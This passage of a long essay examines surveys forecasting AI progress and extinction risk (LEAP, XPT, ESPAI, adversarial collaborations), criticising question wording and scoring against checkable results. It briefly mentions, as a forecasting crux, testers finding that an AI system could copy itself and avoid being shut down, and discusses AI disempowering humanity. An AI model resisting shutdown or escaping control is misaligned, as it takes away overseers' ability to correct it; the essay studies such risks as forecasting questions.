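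The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047. An expert with all the median views would give only a 40% chance of a majority by 2050 (half of 80%) and reach even odds around 2057. The institute's heading for this result calls 2050 the median forecast for when AGI will occur, omitting both the assumption and the panel's vote.

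### A percentage of panelists reported as a probability

A similar substitution had caused a dispute in 2025. LEAP's first survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of its three scenarios as the best match at the end of 2030. On average, experts said 23% would choose "rapid". The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, while a footnote described it as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid". Three different questions were now in play:

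- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey had asked experts only what percentage of the panel would choose a given answer. Two critics raised the problem on an online forum, and the institute had corrected the report by early December 2025. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

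One critic showed how far apart the answers can be, using a person who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose this person thinks the panel will choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and will wrongly choose it 20% of the time if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Even if the panel is wrong only 10% of the time in both cases, the metaprediction is 28%. When a belief is well below 50%, the metaprediction for a fallible panel will usually be higher than the belief, because the panel has more opportunities to say "rapid" wrongly than to miss a rapid outcome.

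To predict the percentage, the person also has to choose one number to represent two very different results. Suppose they see a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expect 49 of the panel's 57 members to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 if it doesn't. If the organisers score answers by squared error, the best answer is the weighted average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, which is about 21.3 panelists, or 37% of the panel. If they use absolute error, the best answer is the median, which is 13 panelists, or 23%, because the lower result is more likely. This matches the 23% chance of rapid progress only by coincidence. LEAP used squared error, so this person should have answered 37%.

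Nobody can correct the published figure by reversing the calculation, because the result depends on how respondents expected the panelists to answer. Under the assumptions above, an answer of 23% would imply that the person considered rapid progress almost impossible. If the person instead expected 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 5% to choose it otherwise, the same answer would imply a 21% chance of rapid progress.

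Respondents may not have done any such calculation. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. One superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread it, and the institute itself had confused the three versions in its report. The answers behind the 23% are therefore probably a mix of beliefs about AI and predictions about votes.

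Members of the institute's team defended asking about votes. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute will be able to count the votes and reward the best forecasts. The team also trusts the panel as a whole more than any one member. Karger gave the example of a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. That person's prediction of how colleagues will vote could still be useful, and the institute could score it. He also argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's findings, because each of the five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

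These are good reasons to ask about votes, but they don't justify reading the answer as a probability of rapid progress. A person who answers 50% might think rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it if it happens. Another might give the same answer because they expect the panel to vote at random.

The critic proposed asking separate questions instead. Respondents would give their own probability for each scenario, then the probability that it will be the panel's most common choice. They would also say what percentage of the panel would agree with them if a given scenario came true. Comparing the answers would show whether someone had misunderstood a question, and the institute could score the forecast of the most common choice in 2030.

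The question about agreement would be harder to score than the critic suggests, because respondents would first have to say which scenario they thought had come true, and could choose the one that made their forecast look best. The survey couldn't offer a prize for accuracy on the question about their own beliefs. But in the 2021 experiment, people who weren't offered such a prize did only about a fifth of a standard deviation worse than the others, so leaving that question unscored might not make the answers much worse.

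## Whether answering and comparing forecasts changes minds

A forecast that nobody can score may still be worth making if it leads someone to reconsider their views. Writing down a number can expose an unexamined assumption, and comparing numbers can reveal an unnoticed disagreement. People may also hear new reasons when they argue about a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. Researchers and forum users have tried all of this with forecasts about AI. People often learned where they disagreed, but most kept roughly their original numbers.

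### Forecasts with reasons attached

A few months before the *AGI Predictions* poll, LessWrong users compared their expectations in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020). Fourteen people shared forecasts, each using Elicit to divide 100% probability among ranges of years in which human-level AI might arrive. Many explained what kind of future each range stood for. Their medians ran from 2030 to after 2100, and the combined median, weighted by readers' votes, was June 2047.

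Ben Pace, one of the organisers, gave a 30% chance that humanity would reach a stable state where nobody could build AGI alone, and then work on safety for as long as it needed. Another user called this "wildly optimistic". Pace agreed and cut the figure to 15%, which now also covered the collapse of civilisation. While revising, he noticed that he had put some probability between 2080 and 2100 that he had meant to put after 2100. His label revealed an assumption that readers could not have seen from the curve alone, where another reader had guessed that a long low stretch stood for a slump in AI research.

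Ethan Perez, who worked on language models, raised his chance of AGI arriving after 2100 or never from 5% to 15% after a colleague's feedback. The organisers counted only two such changes in the thread, his and Pace's, but knew of several more outside it. They thought it had helped that people gave reasons for their probabilities, and that Elicit could overlay several curves on one graph, which made sharp peaks and unusual certainty easy to see. The count probably misses readers who changed their minds without posting.

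A user called Mati Roy gave only a 21% chance that, before 2100, an AI would be better than any living human at any task. When Roy reworded the question to ask about "any game", such an AI felt much closer, although a game is only a task with clear rules. Roy concluded that the first forecast had implicitly included the difficulty of telling an AI exactly what people want.

The thread also made disagreements precise enough to bet on. Daniel Kokotajlo gave AGI a 39% chance by 2030, and another user gave it 5%. A commenter took the average, 22%, and proposed a bet in which Kokotajlo would receive $78 if AGI arrived by then and pay $22 if it didn't. Kokotajlo pointed out that he would have little use for the money if he won. The numbers didn't explain why the two disagreed. In the discussion, the other user argued that a language model could match human writing without being able to plan or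 act, and wondered whether Kokotajlo would already call such a model AGI. Kokotajlo had told Pace that he could probably be moved "fairly easily", but later edited the comment to say that he had thought about the subject a fair amount and expected only small changes.

### Paying forecasters to persuade each other

The XPT tested persuasion on a larger scale. According to Hadshar, its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts explained their forecasts in writing and refined them with teams over four stages. The organisers paid bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well. The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and counted any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. The median forecasts for 2100 were as follows.

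| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

(The experts in the last two rows are the AI specialists.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues write in their journal article that this would be puzzling if everyone had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were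 about the long run.

The pattern fits that explanation, but it would also fit if forecasters thought AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than people. Someone with that view should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The mistaken beliefs about other participants are stronger evidence for the first explanation, since months of discussion should have corrected them.

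Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He described his teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted video calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people the superforecasters were supposed to persuade or learn from had left.

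The two groups still disagreed about extinction risk when they made the same assumption about when AGI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%. Without that assumption, the same groups had put extinction from AI at about 0.2% and 2%. The assumption raised both estimates but left most of the relative gap, so the disagreement was not mainly about timing.

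The two groups also agreed more about how to allocate resources than about probabilities. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks to humanity, both gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster who thought nuclear war was a more likely catastrophe could reasonably do this if AI risk had received too little money so far. An argument could therefore have affected how people would spend money without changing anyone's probability, and the XPT's headline numbers would not have captured that effect.

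### The search for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the institute followed the tournament with a smaller project designed for closer engagement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to answer above 10%. Most of the concerned group were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by others in the effective altruism movement.

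The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions and suggested that participants spend about ten minutes on each forecast.

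For each possible crux, participants estimated how likely it was to come true and, if it did, how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The chance of catastrophe if the crux didn't come true can be calculated from these answers and the participant's overall estimate, which has to be the average of the two conditional chances, weighted by how likely the crux is to come true or not.

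Suppose a concerned person puts the catastrophe at 25%, gives some encouraging development a 20% chance, and would lower the estimate to 6.2% if it happened. If it didn't happen, the estimate would have to rise to 29.7%. Rosenberg and colleagues rate such a question about 5% as informative as an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the people in each group had a question that was 5–10% as informative as the oracle, or more.

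A question can be informative for two people without bringing their forecasts closer together. The invented forecasts below are about whether testers will find a dangerous ability in an AI system by 2030.

| | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe if found | Catastrophe if not found | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga | 60% | 31% | 16% | 25% |
| Piet | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 1% |

Olga's overall forecast is 25% and Piet's is 1%, a gap of 24 points. The gap would grow to 28 points with the finding and shrink to 15.5 without it. An onlooker who gives the finding a 40% chance expects a gap of 0.4 × 28 + 0.6 × 15.5, or 20.5 points. If Olga and Piet had also given the finding a 40% chance, with the same overall forecasts, the expected gap would have stayed at 24 points, because each person's two possible future estimates would average out to the present one. A crux can be expected to narrow a gap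 like theirs only if the two people disagree about how likely it is to come true.

This helps to explain why good cruxes were hard to find. In the XPT, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions. One of the best cruxes in the new project was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Near-term economic effects, which often come up in debates about AI, were weak cruxes.

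The two sides were mostly looking for different evidence. The questions that mattered most to concerned participants were about progress in making AI do what people intend. Sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, since theoretical arguments seldom persuaded them.

Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Outside events explain much of even this small convergence. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because of how policymakers and the public had responded. Only one cited a fact about the argument itself, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four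 lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose.

Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration on other subjects report somewhat more change in their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. But these scholars could often run a new experiment. No experiment could test extinction in 2100, and the institute had deliberately chosen people who disagreed strongly.

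The project did much better at showing where the groups disagreed. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking work. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI will cause at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. The sceptics also saw a substantial risk from AI, but they thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived.

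Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary drew opposite lessons. One thought it natural for the concerned side to rely on long arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one which fails to move proven forecasters is probably not good enough. That is a fair reason for the concerned side to doubt itself. It would be a stronger one if superforecasters had a record of being right about events many decades away, and nobody yet has such a record. (Forecasting Research Institute researchers later found that the XPT's experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall on questions resolving by mid-2025.)

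### An evening at Harvard

People who haven't spent years on the subject may change their minds more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a Harvard event on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares also wrote the paper.

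About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They answered the adapted ESPAI question about extinction or disempowerment by choosing one of seven bands. The median answer moved up one band, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean, calculated from the middle of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 chose a higher band and six chose a lower one.

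The bands make the size of these changes imprecise. A person who moves from 39% to 41% counts as rising by 20 points, while one who moves from 41% to 59% counts as unchanged. The median is even less precise because it can only move from one band to the next. It appears to rise by 20 points, three times as much as the mean.

Newcomers were the most likely to change their estimates. Among the 15 people who said they had previously heard "a little" about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. But participants reported their prior knowledge only after the event. Someone who found the talk eye-opening might have concluded that they had known very little before it, which would help produce this pattern.

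### What a control group would add

Kestin and Soares report that the data are 3,734 times as likely if people tend to move up as they are if people are equally likely to move up or down. That is good evidence that the shift wasn't random, but it doesn't show what caused it. When people answer before and after an event, their answers can change because of the arguments, but also because they are answering twice, want to please the speaker or were influenced by something else in between. Little else can have happened in an hour, but the wish to please the speaker is harder to rule out, although the polling was anonymous.

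A control group would answer the same two surveys without hearing the arguments. Suppose the organisers had randomly sent half of the audience to a talk on black holes instead, and their mean had risen by two points. The estimated effect of the AI event would then be 6.4 − 2, or 4.4 points. If a pollster with no link to the event asked both halves again a month later, that would help separate a lasting change of mind from politeness. The result would still apply only to people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk, 93% of whom agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

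AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll that included a control. Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments and then answered again. The control was only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to producing music, presented like the other arguments as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates, but third from the top for how compelling people found it. Overall, 20% of respondents raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them.

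Much of the change in people's estimates in such a poll therefore has little to do with the content of the argument. Some of it comes from the answer format. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. In an early round with 40 participants, counterarguments were listed under the arguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. At Harvard, the changes were far more one-sided than in the main poll, so the event probably did more than make people answer twice. Still, the poll gives reason to doubt that people who raise their estimates have weighed the argument and found it good.

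### The same question nine months later

LEAP covers a longer period. In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the writer Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7, as a technology of the decade, electricity is at level 8, and agriculture is at level 9. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists gave each level a probability, and the institute used those probabilities as weights to calculate each person's average, or expected, level.

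| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures compare people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters. The average changes were small, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The other 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. Nine months of rapid AI progress could explain the rises, but it is harder to see why the same news would lead 11% of participants to expect AI to matter much less. Some of them may have been disappointed by what AI had done for the economy, and others may have interpreted the levels differently the second time.

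The average rise could come from events, from taking part in the survey or from both. LEAP ran six other waves in between, on subjects such as robotics and AI research, and panelists who had spent hours explaining their forecasts may have come to see AI as more important. Members of the public also took part in LEAP and their answers hardly changed, which is some evidence that taking part didn't cause the rise. But the public isn't a proper control group, because its members may follow AI news less closely than experts do and put less thought into each survey.

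Events seem more likely to be the main cause, since experts and superforecasters had plenty of new information and moved their forecasts in the direction it supported. The institute could check by putting the question to experts who had never answered a LEAP survey. If they also averaged about 8.06, taking part in the panel probably made little difference, whereas an average of 7.86 would make the panel the more likely cause. Asking people why they changed their forecasts would also help, as it did in the adversarial collaboration.

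### The pull of published numbers

After a survey's results are published, later respondents may move their answers towards them. This can be sensible for someone who knows little about AI and learns that thousands of researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%. It becomes a problem when the next survey counts that person's answer as an independent opinion. After the LessWrong thread, the organisers rebuilt Perez's forecast at his suggestion, giving 60% of the weight to another user's curve, and he thought the result represented his beliefs better. If ten people each gave that curve 60% of the weight, one user's opinion would make up 60% of their average forecast.

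The poll by AI Impacts hints that people's estimates do move toward a forecast they are shown. The argument that did worst at raising estimates was that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on human extinction. A reader suggested that the 5% figure, which campaigners quote to alarm people, had instead lowered respondents' estimates, since their median before reading any argument was 11% and their mean was 24%.

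People can also be drawn towards the views of whoever runs a survey. Commenters on *Existential risk from AI survey results* suggested that its unusually high estimates might be due to the influence of a forum discussion or to respondents knowing that the survey's author considered the risk high.

Forecasters who have already thought hard about AI seem much harder to sway. XPT participants saw other people's forecasts for months and had money at stake for predicting them, but still kept their own. Yet in the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because, if trusted peers changed their minds, that would suggest they had seen important new evidence, though it could also reflect a wish to stay in step with them. In either case, peers may readily influence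 forecasters who ignore their opponents' forecasts.

A split-sample experiment could measure how much seeing a forecast shifts people's answers, using only real figures. Before answering, one random group would read that superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, another would read that experts put it at 3%, and a control group would see no figure. To distinguish learning from anchoring, further groups would see the same two numbers attached to something irrelevant, such as the share of a country's land under water. If the irrelevant figures shifted answers as much as the forecasts did, respondents would be reacting to the numbers themselves rather than to the forecasters' knowledge.

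## What the forecasts that can be checked show

Participants in the XPT, ESPAI and LEAP also forecast test scores, prices and other things that can be looked up, and some of those forecasts have now come due. Most groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. So far, there is little evidence that the most accurate forecasters shared a particular view of extinction, or that one way of asking regularly produced better answers, so the results give readers little reason to prefer some of the untestable forecasts to others.

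### The XPT's first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

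Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
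| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

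In both fields, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen. The AI specialists may have understood something that the superforecasters missed, but it is also possible that people who work on a technology usually expect a lot from it, and that AI happened to advance quickly.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

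The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Scores on such events barely distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. If an attack doesn't occur, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and one who gave it a 3% chance gets 0.0009, both close to a perfect score of 0. Two groups can therefore be equally accurate on such questions even if one is much better at judging small risks.

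### Accuracy and views on extinction

The institute also divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Forecasters' accuracy so far therefore can't settle whether 1% or 6% is the better estimate of the risk of human extinction.

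A real link could still exist, because 38 questions measure skill badly. Luck in the scores weakens any correlation with them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If the true correlation between skill and worry about AI were 0.3, and skill accounted for a fifth of the variation in scores, the correlation between scores and worry would be about 0.13. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation needs to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study would miss this link more often than not.

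Luck will matter less as more questions resolve. The next large group of XPT questions, including the one about Nick Bostrom and AGI, resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has similar plans for LEAP. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, it says it looks forward to learning who was most accurate on AI benchmarks and what those people believe about other topics.

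A comparison of forecasters' accuracy on AI benchmarks with their worry about extinction will be hard to interpret. If AI keeps improving quickly, people who expected rapid progress will make the most accurate benchmark forecasts, and many of them worry about extinction because they expect rapid progress. Accuracy and worry would then be correlated even if the most accurate forecasters had no special skill at judging risk. A fairer test would rank forecasters on questions unrelated to the speed of AI progress, or compare people who had made the same forecasts about speed.

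### Have forecasters caught up?

Forecasters were underestimating AI benchmark scores before the XPT began. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had commissioned forecasts of MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks through the forecasting company Hypermind. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he recalls that the first year's results were so high that the forecasters had thought them very unlikely.

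Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts in mid-2022 for the following summer. The MATH result came in at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. Both fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles, where half of a well-calibrated forecaster's results should land. This is a good sign, but two results can't establish much. Sarma and colleagues rank him and the Metaculus community as the best calibrated in the experiment, and Hypermind's superforecasters as the furthest off. Part of his advantage may come from forecasting later, after he had seen the first year's surprise.

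Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey medians with results on five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The forecast for RE-Bench was also about right. The large miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

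Epoch AI called the forecast of 60% for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, "fairly close". A later correction raised the actual result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the gap. The misses on Cybench and OSWorld were both underestimates. The survey's respondents were forecasting only about a year ahead, and they already knew that OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. The XPT's participants, by contrast, had to look almost three years ahead in 2022.

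LEAP's panel had an even shorter horizon for its forecasts of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, which had medians from 3 hours (the public) to 3.5 (superforecasters). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This beat the public's forecast for the whole year and left AI developers more than seven months to gain the 24 minutes needed to pass the superforecasters' median. (METR also publishes task lengths for 50% success. These are longer for the same model, so they can't be used to check this forecast.)

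### Two mathematical problems

Grace and colleagues report that respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems within 27 years, by 2050, but AI took only about three. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that some 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down and give infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that this was one of six problems still unsolved from a list of seven, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

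Another of the six is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs the next day.

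A median of 27 years does not rule out success within three years. If a respondent's beliefs followed the curve 1 − 2^(−t/27), the chance of success within three years would be 7%. A gamma curve with the same median and k = 2, which rises more slowly at first, gives 1.5%. The outcome was unlikely on either curve, but a published median doesn't show how unlikely, because that depends on the early part of the curve.

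ESPAI also has no rule for how much human help disqualifies a result. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach in the Riemann proof and Claude supplied key steps. OpenAI's agents worked more independently but relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

LEAP's question avoids this difficulty by also counting AI assistance. In 2025, its median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, about 20% by 2030, and 60% by 2040. For 2040, Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Within about a year of the forecasts, AI had twice solved a Millennium Prize Problem in the everyday sense of "solve".

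The question is still formally open. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, points out that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. Its *Millennium Prize Rules* require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. According to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, the institute called the Navier–Stokes problem "apparently" settled on 11 September but still lists it as active. The institute can't award a prize for either proof before autumn 2028. It awarded the prize for the only earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture, seven years after publication, and a similar delay now would mean no award until 2033 or later.

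Mayland's own forecasts were 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. His 2027 forecast was low because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to complete the two-year wait. Suppose another panelist had foreseen the proofs of 2026 but overlooked the rule and answered 40% for 2027. When the question resolves as "no", that person's Brier score will be 0.16 and Mayland's will be 0.0004. The difference will reflect how carefully each read the rules, so anyone who used it to decide whose views on AI to trust would choose the wrong person, at least about the speed of progress.

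The median expert gave 10% for 2027, which suggests that many panelists overlooked the rule or expected somebody to waive it. Their answers are probably closer to forecasts of AI's mathematical ability than the official wording implies, so it is reasonable to compare them with the proofs now instead of waiting for the prize.

### AI systems against human forecasters

In LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, respondents forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the medians as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

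By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. In February, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, had cited the superforecasters' large lead on these same questions as evidence that people were still ahead of AI.

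LEAP's question remains open because a tie doesn't count as a win, but the tie came early enough that the forecasts of 2030 and 2033 look late. In October 2025, the institute used a straight-line extrapolation to project parity in November 2026, only a few months after it seems to have happened. Extrapolating the trend did well here, as it did in the XPT.

Several panelists doubted that beating the benchmark would mean much. The superforecasters answered in 2024 and the AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The institute also tests many systems, and one of them could beat the benchmark by luck.

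Metaculus avoids the first problem by having people and AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). The human forecasters had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

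A high p-value alone doesn't show that two teams are equal, since a very small or noisy test could also produce one. But the implied standard error here is roughly 3.2 points, so the true difference is probably within about six points either way, which rules out a gap like the one a year earlier. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the combined ranking, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. If LEAP had asked when the best AI teams would match top forecasters, rather than beat a particular score, 2026 would be a reasonable answer.

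### How much one surprise proves

The Riemann proof astonished experts. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes the mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had not expected to see even a weaker version proved in his lifetime. Earlier in the autumn, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year. The proof does not by itself make that forecast a failure, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

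Suppose Rosa gives each of 20 unrelated events a 5% chance. If she is calibrated, one of them should happen on average, and there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If one does, journalists will write about it and ignore the other 19. If four or more happen, her critics have a much better case that her probabilities were too low, because this would happen to a calibrated forecaster only 1.6% of the time.

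A single surprising result is some evidence about which forecast was better if the question was chosen beforehand. A forecast of 20% gives an event four times the probability that a forecast of 5% does, so if the event happens, that is evidence for the 20% forecast. It doesn't show that 5% was unreasonable, and it is much weaker evidence if someone picked the question because the result was surprising.

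The XPT's four AI results look like the stronger kind of evidence, since the organisers chose the questions in 2022. If the results were unrelated, the superforecasters' four probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the results were closely related, because better language models raise scores on all four questions. If the scores always rose together, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. The true figure is somewhere between these two, but nobody asked the superforecasters for it.

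Forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did on MATH in 2022, the Olympiad in 2025 and famous mathematical problems in 2026. The shared direction of these errors is more informative than any single error. It is good evidence that forecasters repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about plumbing or running a hospital ward, which ESPAI's later dates also cover.

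### Which form of question is more accurate?

Resolved milestones could also help researchers choose between ESPAI's two ways of asking for dates. They would use each respondent's curve to find the probability of a milestone by a given date, then score that probability against what happened. Because AI Impacts assigned respondents to the two forms at random, a lasting difference in accuracy would come from the questions.

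Suppose the fixed-years group gives each of ten milestones a 25% chance of happening within ten years, and the fixed-probabilities group's curves imply a 45% chance. The two groups' average Brier scores would be as follows.

| Milestones reached | Fixed years (25%) | Fixed probabilities (45%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.2125 | 0.2325 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.2625 | 0.2425 |

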